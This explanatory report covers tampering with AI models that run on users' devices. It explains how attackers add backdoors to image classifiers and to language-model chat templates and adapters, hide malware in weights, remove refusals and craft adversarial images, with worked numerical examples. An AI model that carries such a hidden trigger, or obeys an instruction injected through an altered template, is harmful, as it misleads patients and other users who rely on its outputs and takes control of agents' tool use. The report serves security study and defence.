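# Tampering with and Misuse of AI Models That Run on the User's Own Device

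## What an on-device model consists of and who can change it

An on-device model is an AI model whose files are stored on the user's own phone, PC or other device, which also runs the model. The usual alternative is a cloud model, which runs on the vendor's servers. The device sends them a photo or a question and receives only the result. Engineers call running a finished model on a new input inference, and distinguish it from training, the process that produces the model and takes far more computation. An on-device model is normally trained on the vendor's machines and then compressed, so it reaches the device ready for inference.

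Vendors have several reasons to ship models this way. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of AI in mobile apps, lists privacy, because sensitive data can stay on the device; speed, because nothing has to cross a network; and offline use. Cost matters at least as much. When Microsoft (2025) built a small language model into its Edge browser, it named lower cost than cloud services as the most important benefit for web developers, since the visitor's own hardware does the computing. Health care and finance vendors also have a legal reason, because regulation in those fields often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out.

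A vendor that puts a model on a user's device gives up control of the model's files. The user can send inputs and read outputs, as with a cloud model, but can also copy, inspect, edit or replace the files. Anyone who has broken into the device can do the same.

### From a photo to a label

Huang and colleagues use the example of a phone app that checks photos of skin for signs of cancer. Several components turn a photo into an answer, and each affects what the user reads.

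Input processing comes first. Phones take pictures of different sizes, but the model accepts only one fixed format. The app's code shrinks the picture, perhaps to 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the colour values, for instance from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. With three colour values per pixel, the photo is now a list of 150,528 numbers.

These numbers go into the model, which is a file or a small group of files. Most of its bulk consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The file also holds a computation graph, the list of operations, in order, that the device has to perform. A typical operation multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

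y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, and the w's and b are weights. The model repeats such steps many thousands of times across its layers, and the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. The app needs a list of labels to interpret these scores. If the scores are 0.08, 0.81 and 0.11, the second is the highest, so the app looks up the second label and finds "melanoma". The list may be stored inside the model file or next to it.

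Developers package all this in a few standard formats, including LiteRT, Core ML and ExecuTorch. They usually compress the weights too. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value that takes up less space. For example, four billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 32 bits each, but 4 gigabytes at eight bits each.

A model file needs a runtime, the software that loads it and carries out its computation. The runtime reads the graph, reserves memory for intermediate results and assigns each operation to a suitable processor. This can be the phone's main processor, its graphics chip or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip made for this kind of arithmetic. If the developer encrypted the model file, it has to be decrypted before the processor can compute with its numbers.

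Many apps run the computation in ordinary memory, which the device's operating system controls. Some designs move all of it, or only selected layers, into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor and memory that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Finally, the app converts the label into a recommendation for the patient, in this case to see a dermatologist. The patient sees only that recommendation, so they cannot tell from the screen whether it resulted from an altered resizing step, weight, operation or label list.

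### Language models and refusals

A language model has the same parts but works with text instead of pixels. A tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary and a set of rules to split the user's text into words and word fragments and replace each with a number. The model then computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. The software selects one entry, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

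Many on-device language models also accept adapters, small extra sets of weights that specialize the model for one task. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* describes the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as a way to tune a model without retraining all of it. LoRA leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so the device computes with W + BA. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million numbers. With a width of eight, B and A together contain only 32,000, less than one percent as many, but they can noticeably change the behaviour of the whole model. For anyone concerned with tampering, an adapter therefore deserves as much attention as the much larger file of model weights.

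Vendors train their language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This trained habit, called refusal, is stored in the model's weights along with grammar and general knowledge, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Refusal removal means changing the weights so that the model no longer declines such requests. A vendor may also install other models that screen text for harmful content, but on a local device these are files too.

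### How common these models are

Google has included Gemini Nano, a small language model, in its Chrome browser since 2024. Chrome uses it to summarize pages, help with writing, organize tabs and warn of scams, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, and websites can call it through programming interfaces. Most users never choose to install it. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the download normally starts the first time a website or feature needs the model. Chrome then tests the graphics chip and picks a larger variant, such as one with four billion weights, or a smaller one, such as one with two billion. It can also run the model on the main processor if the machine meets other requirements. The installed files take up about 4 gigabytes, but Chrome requires about 20 gigabytes of free space before it starts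 the download, according to Kerns's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026).

Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time the browser starts, and for new adapters daily. Each model update is a complete new file, which Chrome downloads in the background and swaps in while the browser is running. Any changes a person makes to the old weights should therefore last only until the next update, unless they also block updates. A website that relies on the local model cannot query which version is installed.

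This quiet delivery led to a public dispute in May 2026. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, reported in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that the model had arrived in a Chrome profile no human had ever used. He had created the profile on April 23 for an automated audit of websites. The macOS log of file changes showed that Chrome created the model's folder the next afternoon and moved the finished weights into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. An Engadget reporter found the file in the same place on another Mac and agreed in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* that Chrome never asks for consent.

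Hanff argues that this breaks European law. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, and Chrome works without the model. In a reply printed in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google said that the model powers scam detection without sending data to the cloud, that Chrome removes it when the device runs short of resources, and that a switch to turn it off had been reaching users since February. Google did not address consent in the reply. Not everyone had the switch, either. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) found it on a Windows machine but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. Where the switch is available, it works better than deleting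 the files by hand, which does not stop Chrome from downloading them again.

Timing may explain part of the factual disagreement. According to Google's documentation, a website can start the download just by checking whether the model is available, if scam detection is on and the check comes soon after a new profile starts up. An automated browser visiting sites with a day-old profile could well meet those conditions.

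The location of the files is more important for tampering than the other details in Hanff's account. They were in the user's own profile folder, and on macOS the user's account owned the weights file and had permission to read and write it. Programs that the user runs generally have the same permission. The weights were stored with configuration files, a cache for adapters and data for checking the contents. Chrome registered four smaller models at the same moment, which Hanff identifies as models for text safety and for routing prompts.

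Google does not publish the number of devices with Gemini Nano. Hanff's estimates of the climate impact assume between 100 million and one billion devices, about 3 to 30 percent of Chrome's users, but these figures are illustrative and not based on a count.

Microsoft goes further and builds such models into the operating system. Its Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a powerful NPU, come with a language model named Phi Silica and with models that generate and edit images. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* states that Windows Update keeps these models current. Microsoft has since extended Phi Silica to some other PCs. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced a successor to Phi Silica with 2.3 billion weights instead of 3.8 billion, planned for general release in late January 2027. Aion Instruct already replaced an older model, Phi-4-mini, in the Edge browser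 in November 2026, according to *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has also published Aion Instruct's weights for anyone to download, so people can study or modify the model without a Windows PC.

Phone apps have long included models, most of them small and built for a single task. Huang and colleagues mention apps that fill in missing parts of images, answer questions about a text or identify who is speaking in a recording. App developers often adapt the same public models, so an attacker who has studied one app can attack others more easily. Language models are now arriving on phones too, including the two smallest models in Google's Gemma 4 family.

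### Attackers and their aims

A device owner, an intruder or a distributor can change an on-device model. The owner has the model on their own phone or PC and can work on it for as long as they like, with any tools they choose. An intruder has broken into someone else's device and can do whatever the stolen access permits. Chrome's security policy explicitly excludes attackers who control the user's account. A distributor alters the model before it reaches the device, for instance by republishing an app or uploading a modified model to a public collection. One person can fill more than one of these roles; for example, someone who republishes an altered app has usually taken the original apart on their own phone first.

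Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to deceive the person relying on the model, who need not be the person holding the device. Others want the model to do what its vendor forbids. An attacker may also leave the model unchanged and use it as a tool. In *Living off the Local Model*, Lucas (2026) did this with Gemini Nano in a simulated break-in. The table gives one example for each practical combination of position and aim.

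| | Deceive the person relying on the model | Make the model do what its vendor forbids | Use the unaltered model as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Device owner** | A courier alters the face-recognition model on their own phone so that the employer's app accepts a stand-in | A PC owner removes the refusals from a language model | – |
| **Intruder** | Someone alters the skin app on a patient's phone so that it labels melanoma as harmless | – | Someone who has broken into a PC uses the browser's language model to search the victim's files for passwords |
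| **Distributor** | Someone republishes a traffic-sign app whose model misreads any sign with a certain sticker | Someone uploads a language model without refusals for others to download | – |

The traffic-sign model in the table contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the sticker, and the app works normally on signs without it.

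The empty cells are unlikely but possible combinations. An owner who uses an unaltered model is just a user, and a distributor alters models by definition. An intruder could strip the refusals from a victim's language model, but it would be easier to do this at home on a copy. In the distributor's two examples, a warning label would protect people who install the traffic-sign app, because they do not know what they are getting, but not people who download a model without refusals, because they usually want one.

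### What access to a model makes possible

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by the part of the system they access. An input-level adversary controls only what goes into the model. A model-level adversary reads or changes the model's files. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the computation while it runs, for example by reading decrypted weights from memory.

An attacker may control a model's inputs, access its files or observe its computation, and these levels of access differ in how realistic they are. Controlling another person's inputs is difficult because users normally point their own cameras. Accessing model files is much easier because the vendor ships them to everyone and an attacker can work on a private copy. Observing the computation is practical on one's own device, but considerably harder on someone else's or where hardware isolates it. A device owner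 can therefore act at every level on their own device, and has difficulty only when the target is another person.

Huang and colleagues sort the published attacks on mobile models into five groups: inputs crafted to cause errors, backdoors, direct changes to weights, theft of the model, and attacks that drain the battery or slow the device down. From this review, they conclude that "local model exposure does not directly translate into system-level exploitability", meaning that having the model does not in itself give someone a working attack on other people.

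The skin app shows why. An attacker can install it, extract the model and calculate a slight change to a photo that switches the app's result from "melanoma" to "harmless". But the patient takes the photo on their own phone, and the attacker still has to get the altered pixels into it. If the attacker edits the model instead, the edited copy is on the attacker's phone. To get it to the patient, the attacker must break into the patient's phone or persuade the patient to install a doctored app. The edit must also leave ordinary results intact, or someone will notice. Encryption or an unusual file format may prevent the attacker from recovering a complete model at all. Attacks meant to drain the battery may not work on every phone, since a model that wastes energy on one chip may run normally on another.

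This is a useful correction to papers that only demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but it does not apply to everything in the table. When a PC owner wants a language model without refusals, the attacker and the user are the same person, so there is no victim's device to reach. The five groups do not include refusal removal or the use of an unaltered model by an intruder, who has already gained access to the device.

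Research on defences is skewed towards protecting the vendor's intellectual property. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against on-device inference and defences for it. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with intellectual property theft, compared with half of the proposed defences. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs crafted to cause errors, but none of the defence papers addressed them. Much of the available protection therefore keeps a model secret for the company that made it, which is of limited help to a patient who needs a correct label.

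## Changing predictions by editing the model or the files around it

Anyone who can write to a model's files can change its predictions, sometimes by changing a single number. In *Guarding AI Models From Malicious Alterations in the AI PC Era*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Flores, Lin and Reyes demonstrated this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier that Microsoft includes among its sample programs for Windows developers. After they changed a single bias in the model file, the model labelled every animal photo "goldfish", including one of a red panda.

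A bias is the constant b in the formula for a single operation, and the model adds it whatever the input. In the last layer each possible answer has its own bias, so raising one of them raises the score of that answer for every picture. Image classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with a formula named softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

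p(goldfish) = e^s(goldfish) / (e^s(red panda) + e^s(fox) + e^s(goldfish))

Suppose a photo of a red panda produces scores of 6 for red panda, 3 for fox and −1 for goldfish. An attacker who adds 12 to the goldfish bias raises the goldfish score to 11, so the model labels the photo as a goldfish.

| | Original score | Original probability | Score after the edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
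| **Red panda** | 6 | 95.2% | 6 | 0.7% |
| **Fox** | 3 | 4.7% | 3 | 0.03% |
| **Goldfish** | −1 | 0.1% | 11 | 99.3% |

Each added point multiplies the odds of goldfish against any other animal by about 2.7, so 12 points multiply them by about 163,000. A photo of another animal would still get the right label only if that animal originally scored more than 12 points higher than goldfish.

People notice an edit this crude by the second or third photo, because the result never changes. A smaller edit causes fewer errors. If the attacker adds 5 instead of 12, goldfish scores 4 and red panda still wins with 6. The model mislabels only photos on which goldfish was already within five points of the lead. But the attacker cannot choose those photos, and an edit small enough to escape notice may have no effect in the one case the attacker cares about.

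Tampering also takes longer to notice when the altered model's answer is usually correct anyway. Flores and colleagues give the example of a factory that uses an AI model to find defective products. If one product in a hundred is defective, a model that passes everything is still right 99 percent of the time. A plant making 10,000 items a day would ship 100 defective ones, and the first sign might be an empty reject bin or a customer complaint. Their other example is a security camera that saves storage by recording only when its model detects an object or some activity. If the altered model labels a burglar as a goldfish, the camera does not start recording. The owner of a quiet yard expects few recordings and may discover the problem only when looking for footage of a break-in.

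### A hidden branch in the computation graph

With a backdoor, the attacker can choose when the model fails. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, inserted backdoors into finished image models without retraining them. In ordinary software, a backdoor can be a single if-statement. A computation graph normally performs the same arithmetic on every input and has no such statement, so the team built an equivalent out of arithmetic. They placed a trigger detector beside the original model. This is a small network that receives the same picture and estimates whether the trigger is in it. The graph turns the estimate into a switch m, which is 1 if the trigger seems to be present and 0 otherwise, and then computes:

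final output = m × (attacker's output) + (1 − m) × (original output)

For an ordinary picture, m is 0 and the user gets the original output. When the trigger appears, m is 1 and the user gets the attacker's output instead. The original weights do not change. The detector does not depend on how the original model works, so an attacker can reuse it in other models.

The detector has about 31,000 weights, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2, a common classifier for phones. The team needed only five photos of a trigger object to train it. For a realistic test, 30 volunteers took 12 photos each, some with one of three trigger objects and some without.

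| Trigger object | Photos with the trigger that set off the backdoor | Detector's accuracy on all photos |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert icon on a phone screen** | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| **Face mask** | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| **Handwritten letter T** | 58.1% | 78.5% |

Holding up the icon triggered the backdoor 89.3 percent of the time, while a handwritten letter failed about four times in ten. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 93.5 percent, but that figure also counts photos without a trigger that the detector correctly ignored. On five well-known image classifiers, the added branch took less than two milliseconds per picture. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes detected triggers that were not there.

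Li and colleagues then tried the attack on real apps. Among 43,507 Android apps they found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. An automated program replaced the model in each app and repackaged the app, and 54 of the results ran normally. The other 62 attempts failed for these reasons:

- 34 apps had protection against repackaging. Such an app can, for example, check the developer's signature when it starts and crash if the signature is wrong.
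- 18 apps contained models that the program could not decode.
- 8 apps had models for sound, text or other inputs that are not colour pictures.
- 2 apps converted their pictures to a number format that the detector could not use.

Li and colleagues regard every cause of failure except repackaging protection as a gap in their prototype. If more programming closed those gaps, the attack would work on 82 of the 116 apps, or 71 percent. Success here means only that the app did not crash with the altered model inside, not that anyone could get the altered app onto another person's phone.

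The 54 apps included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, a skin cancer detector and a screening app for diabetic eye disease. The team demonstrated the effect in detail on three types of app. A traffic-sign app displayed "no stopping" for a stop sign with a trigger sticker. A face authentication app identified a person holding the trigger as someone else. An app that reads out banknotes to visually impaired people identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints, which is worth less than two euros. The team also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and no engine flagged them. Most of these engines search for suspicious code, and the attack changes no code.

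### Backdoors in the weights

Anyone who compares the altered graph with the original can see the extra operations in an added branch. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, avoided this by keeping the graph and changing the weights. Models in apps come in a form suited only to inference, so the team first rebuilt an equivalent model that they could train. They did not have the vendor's training data, but they used the list of labels to work out what kinds of pictures to collect. They then retrained the copy on ordinary pictures together with pictures that carried a trigger and the attacker's label. Their method, BARWM, uses a separate neural network to generate a different trigger for each picture, too faint for people to see.

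The team extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps, and 40 of these models were image classifiers. They understood the purpose and labels of 11 classifiers well enough to attack them, including models for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia. The table compares the averages for these 11 models, including a variant that the team retrained with a plain white square as the trigger.

| | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Success on pictures with the trigger |
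|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered models** | 91.2% | – |
| **BARWM, invisible trigger** | 91.2% | 96.4% |
| **Retraining with a white square** | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| **DeepPayload** | 87.9% | 83.9% |

Most of the improvement over DeepPayload comes from retraining, since a white square works almost as well as the invisible pattern. The invisible pattern mainly makes the trigger harder to spot. It is less practical than a sticker on a road sign, which works through anyone's camera, because a program has to calculate the pattern for each picture and add it to the image file before the model processes it. Wei and colleagues describe a security camera that labels a rifle as a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene, but in their tests they added the pattern to existing images and did not photograph a physical trigger.

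Wei and colleagues also re-tested DeepPayload on standard classifiers. On two larger models, ResNet50 and VGG16, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 36.7 and 35.0 percentage points, whereas Li and colleagues, who invented DeepPayload, had measured a loss of 0.9 points on each. Wei and colleagues suggest that the added branch disrupts the processing in deeper models. This seems inconsistent with the design, because the branch runs beside the original model and does not alter its calculations. A more likely explanation is that the detector often reports a trigger in ordinary pictures. DeepPayload's success rate was also 87.5 percent on both larger models and 68.4 percent on both smaller ones, which could mean that the detector received differently scaled pixel values in the two pairs. If so, an attacker who adds the same branch to an unfamiliar model without testing it may cause errors that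 users notice.

### Rewriting selected weights

Retraining changes weights throughout a model, but an attacker can also change its predictions by overwriting only a few weights. For example, one number inside a model might be close to 0 for ordinary pictures and 1 for pictures with the trigger. If the attacker raises the weight connecting this number to the "harmless" label from 0 to 8, results for ordinary pictures barely change, but the trigger adds 8 points to the "harmless" score.

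In a real model, the attacker must find suitable weights among millions, most of which affect many results at once. Earlier attacks relied on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. Qi (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, criticized this reliance and argued that such attacks received little attention partly because there were few real-world demonstrations. Attacks that need gradients are especially difficult on phones, where the software that runs models normally cannot compute them.

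Two researchers who co-wrote the mobile security survey published an attack called TYPHON with others in 2026. Huang and colleagues explain that it rebuilds a writable copy of the model and calculates the malicious weights without any training. The new weights can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor, while ordinary results remain usable. They still list finding the right weights as an open problem, because the attacker has to do it without gradients and without spoiling normal performance.

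THEMIS, a tool by some of the same researchers, uses a similar method of rewriting weights to mark a vendor's model so that the vendor can recognize stolen copies. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81 percent. It failed on the others because of repackaging protection or encryption that it could not undo. When the team had no labelled data for a model, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by as much as 12.8 percentage points. Attackers could thus rewrite weights in most of these apps, but those without suitable data would find it harder to avoid visible damage. Attackers can also change weights in memory by flipping individual bits while the model runs, which leaves the file intact.

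### Backdoors that appear after compression

A developer may download a model at full precision, test it and then compress it for phones. Ma and colleagues designed an attack in 2023 that exploits this order. Huang and colleagues describe it as a backdoor that is dormant in the full-precision model and is activated by the rounding errors from standard compression to eight bits.

A simplified calculation shows how rounding can do this. Suppose the trigger sets three inputs to 1 and their weights are 0.6, 0.6 and −1.2. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, so the trigger has no effect. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, the weights become 1, 1 and −1, and the total is 1. A later layer can turn this difference into the attacker's label. Eight-bit compression has 256 levels, so its errors are much smaller, but a model has so many weights that an attacker can make these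 errors add up.

This attack suits a distributor who supplies models to developers. The developer unknowingly activates the backdoor by compressing the model, so tests of the original model don't reveal it, even if they include the trigger. Tests of the compressed file could reveal the backdoor, but only if they include the trigger or something very similar.

### Malware hidden among the weights

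Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. *MalModel* (Hua, 2024) did this by replacing some of the bytes in the weights, using seven models and seven malware samples. The aim is to leave the model's predictions unchanged so that users have no reason to suspect the app. In a real app, the malware could download files, read text-message records and take screenshots. The model's runtime calculates with the weights but does not execute them, so the attack also needs code to extract and start the malware.

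The later journal version of *MalModel* reports that the method worked on 41 percent of the apps with on-device models and that VirusTotal flagged none of the resulting malware. The method slowed the models by at most 39 milliseconds and, in the best case, reduced accuracy by only 0.35 percent. Such a model is dangerous to the phone's owner even if all its predictions are correct.

### Label lists and image preparation

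An attacker can falsify the result without changing the model. The app in the SqueezeNet sample reads the names of the animals from a text file. Flores and colleagues edited that file and could make the app display any text. In the skin app, someone who swapped "melanoma" and "harmless" in its list of labels would reverse the two results. A check of the model file alone would not detect the swap, because that file would still be identical to the vendor's original.

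Some model files contain their own label list, but the app may not use it. Flores and colleagues mention YOLOv8, a popular model that finds objects in pictures. Its file lists 80 kinds of object only for reference, and the app's own code has to match the model's output with the right names. An error or a malicious change in that code has the same effect as an altered list.

The code that prepares a picture for the model is just as sensitive. If it normally divides colour values by 255 and an attacker removes that step, the model receives values 255 times larger than those it was trained on. A mid-grey pixel, for example, arrives as 128 instead of 0.5. Swapping the red and blue values would do subtler damage, such as making reddish skin appear bluish to the model. An attacker who edits this code also doesn't need DeepPayload's arithmetic, because ordinary code can contain an if-statement.

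Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined 517 Android apps for this weakness. Of the 320 that used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made AI functions for apps, the team could attack 81.6 percent without changing the model. They inserted code that interfered with steps such as resizing, rotation and colour scaling, which made the models less accurate and affected their speed. The attack required repackaging the app, so protection against repackaging should stop both this attack and DeepPayload.

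### Prompts and templates in language models

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. DeepPayload accepted only colour pictures. Wei and colleagues attacked 11 app models, all of them classifiers. They expect that their method would also make models that locate objects miss some, report false ones or mark the wrong place, but they did not test this. Huang and colleagues note that security research on mobile AI has hardly examined language models. The evidence on language models comes mainly from those that people download from public collections and run on their own computers.

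A language model receives a whole conversation as one text. This text usually begins with a system prompt, in which the app's developer tells the model how to behave. A chat template, a short program that comes with the model, puts the system prompt, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the format the model learned during training, and marks where each part begins. Models learn to give instructions in the system prompt more weight than other text, so changing them can affect every reply.

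The system prompt is the simplest target. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Guo and Cai, who persistently changed a model's behaviour by editing only the system prompt. To do this, an attacker must control the software that runs the model. An intruder on a personal device may have that control, and someone who republishes an altered app has it too.

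Fogel and colleagues altered the chat template instead. Their template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds the phrase, it inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's system prompt, and otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original. The weights do not change. The team tested 18 models from seven families with four different runtimes:

- With the trigger, the average accuracy of factual answers fell from 90 to 15 percent.
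- In a separate test, the models included web addresses chosen by the attacker in more than 80 percent of triggered replies.
- Without the trigger, the team measured no loss of quality.

The team also tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to complete tasks. In 3,868 test runs on two benchmarks, the altered templates took control of the agents' tool use and got past every defence that the benchmarks offered. Many such defences filter what the user types or what the agent reads on web pages, but the hidden instruction is in neither because the template adds it directly to the model's input.

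Vendors deliberately train models to follow their system prompts, and the attack exploits this. A model that follows its system prompt reliably also follows a malicious instruction placed there, and Fogel and colleagues warn that more obedient models may be easier to exploit this way. Software updates may not stop the attack. A flaw in one popular runtime once let a chat template run arbitrary code on the user's computer, and isolating the template from the rest of the computer fixes that. The new attack uses only ordinary template functions, so it also works on a runtime without the flaw.

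The way people share models makes this attack realistic for a distributor. Vendors often publish only the full-precision weights, and volunteers compress them into GGUF, a format that puts the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template into one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Users often take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe. Fogel and colleagues found that their altered files passed all of the site's automated security scans, which focus on unsafe code rather than on what a template means. A possible remedy is to compare each template with known good versions, which should be feasible because all these files contain only 3,130 different templates.

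Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar attack in *BadTemplate*, but their template inserts the malicious instruction into every conversation and relies on the model to follow it only when the trigger is present. In their experiments, the models sorted sentences into categories, and a particular word or sentence caused them to choose the attacker's category. Across six open and three closed models, the success rate reached 100 percent in the best cases. Sorting sentences is a narrower task than answering factual questions. The results for closed models also matter less in practice, since their vendors usually apply the template on their own servers, where a distributor can't change it.

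Because the instruction is always present, anyone who reads the complete text sent to the model can find it without knowing the trigger. With the template by Fogel and colleagues, that text would look normal until the trigger appeared, so the person would have to read the template itself. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's scans missed the files altered by BadTemplate, and that a language model asked to judge the templates caught only a small fraction.

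### Tokenizers and adapters

The template that Wang and colleagues altered is part of the tokenizer package, so an attacker who replaces this package can add a backdoor without supplying any weights. Neither team changed the tokenizer's vocabulary, but in principle an attacker could swap its entries, as with a label list. If someone swapped the numbers for "increase" and "decrease", the model would receive the opposite of what the user wrote. The same vocabulary converts the model's reply back into text, so the swap would also reverse these words in the reply. Like the goldfish edit, it would affect every conversation that contains either word.

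Adapters can carry more selective changes. In the smallest possible LoRA adapter, the narrow tables A and B shrink to a single row a and a single column b. For an input x and the original weights W, the layer then computes:

Wx + b(a · x)

The product a · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern a. If this product is close to zero for ordinary text and large for text with a trigger, the adapter adds b only when the trigger appears. The example with one rewritten weight works the same way, but here the change comes in a separate small file and the main model is unchanged.

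Related experiments show that training can store such behaviour in a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues describe Virtual Prompt Injection, an earlier attack that retrained a language model so that, whenever a trigger appeared, it behaved as if the attacker's text preceded the user's message. Developers use adapters for this kind of retraining, so an adapter could plausibly deliver the same backdoor. These experiments do not show how small such an adapter could be or how well it would work on the compressed models in phones and browsers. Adapters are also one way to remove a model's refusals.

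### From an edited copy to another person's device

A device owner can make any of these edits, but deceives another person only if that person relies on the model's predictions, as the employer does in the courier example. The obstacles that intruders and distributors face depend on the edit.

| Edit | Who is in a position to make it | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias or label list** | Intruder who can write to the app's folder; distributor | The errors affect all inputs, so people may notice them |
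| **Added branch in the graph** | Distributor of a repackaged app; intruder | The app may detect repackaging, and the trigger has to appear in the victim's picture |
| **Retrained or rewritten weights** | Distributor; intruder | The attacker needs suitable data or has to find the right weights |
| **Backdoor activated by compression** | Distributor who supplies models to developers | A developer has to choose the model and compress it in the expected way |
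| **Image preparation** | Distributor of a repackaged app | The app may detect repackaging |
| **System prompt** | Intruder; distributor of an altered app | The attacker needs control over the software that runs the model |
| **Chat template or tokenizer** | Distributor of a downloadable model; intruder | The victim has to choose that copy, and for a backdoor also use the trigger |
| **Adapter** | Distributor; intruder | The adapter works only with the model for which the attacker made it |

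The location of the files largely determines what an intruder can do. Flores and colleagues note that Windows Store apps are in a protected folder, where changing files requires special permission. Chrome's model is easier to alter because it is in the user's own profile folder. Some Android apps download their models after installation or keep them in storage that other apps can reach. Li and colleagues point out that both practices let attackers bypass repackaging protection, but they did not test how many apps are vulnerable.

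Distributors do not have to break into each device, but someone has to install their version. Careful app store checks make this difficult for repackaged apps. It is easier with language models, because users of public collections are used to downloading compressed copies from strangers. Models such as Gemini Nano reach the device directly from the vendor, so an attacker would have to interfere with the vendor's own development or delivery. RAND's guide *Model Manipulation* lists several ways to do that, including compromising a supplier, using an employee with access, stealing passwords, and tampering while the vendor builds or packages the model. RAND rates the difficulty of altering a model as moderate and the consequences as high. Its guide covers AI systems in general, however, and tampering with a vendor's tightly controlled release is harder than anonymously uploading an altered model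 to a public collection.

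## Using a copied model to find inputs that it misreads

An attacker can also leave the victim's model unaltered and change only its input. Someone with a copy of the model can try altered inputs in private until one produces the wrong result. If the victim's device runs the same model, that input will normally produce the same error there. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) demonstrated this on the nudity detector that Google supplies for Android phones.

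### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is usually too small for people to notice. In a well-known case, an image classifier labels an altered picture of a panda a gibbon, although people still see a panda.

Random specks rarely have this effect. The attacker has to know which pixels to brighten and which to darken, and can learn this from the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. Vendors use gradients during training to adjust the weights so that the model makes fewer errors, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture so that the model makes an error.

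A simplified filter shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a photo by a weight of either 0.002 or −0.002 and adds up the products to get a score s. It converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) and blurs the photo if the result is above 50 percent. A harmless photo scores −1.5, or 18 percent. The attacker now raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other number by 0.01. The score rises by

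150,528 × 0.002 × 0.01 ≈ 3

to 1.5, or 82 percent, so the filter blurs the photo. No colour value has moved by more than three of its 256 levels. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.008.

A real model is more complicated than a single sum, and its gradient changes as the picture changes. Attack programs therefore make many small changes, recalculating the gradient after each one, and keep every pixel close to its original value. This works best on images and sound, and is harder with text because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.

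Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can inspect the model's structure and weights, and black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient for all 150,528 input numbers in a single calculation. Estimating it without a copy, by changing one number at a time, would take more than 150,000 queries for each step. More efficient black-box methods need far fewer, but the server's operator can still limit, log or charge for queries. The vendor does not notice an attack that runs on the attacker's own computer.

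### The nudity detector in SafetyCore

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as a system service that Android apps can use to detect unwanted content. At the time of the study, only Google Messages used it. When a user turns on sensitive content warnings, Messages uses SafetyCore to check pictures for nudity, blurs any that seem to contain it, and displays a warning.

The warnings are off by default for adults and on for teenagers, who can turn them off. Younger users often have an account that a parent supervises. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, these children can neither turn off the warnings nor uninstall SafetyCore, but their parents can change the setting. Even a supervised child can view or send the picture after reading the warning.

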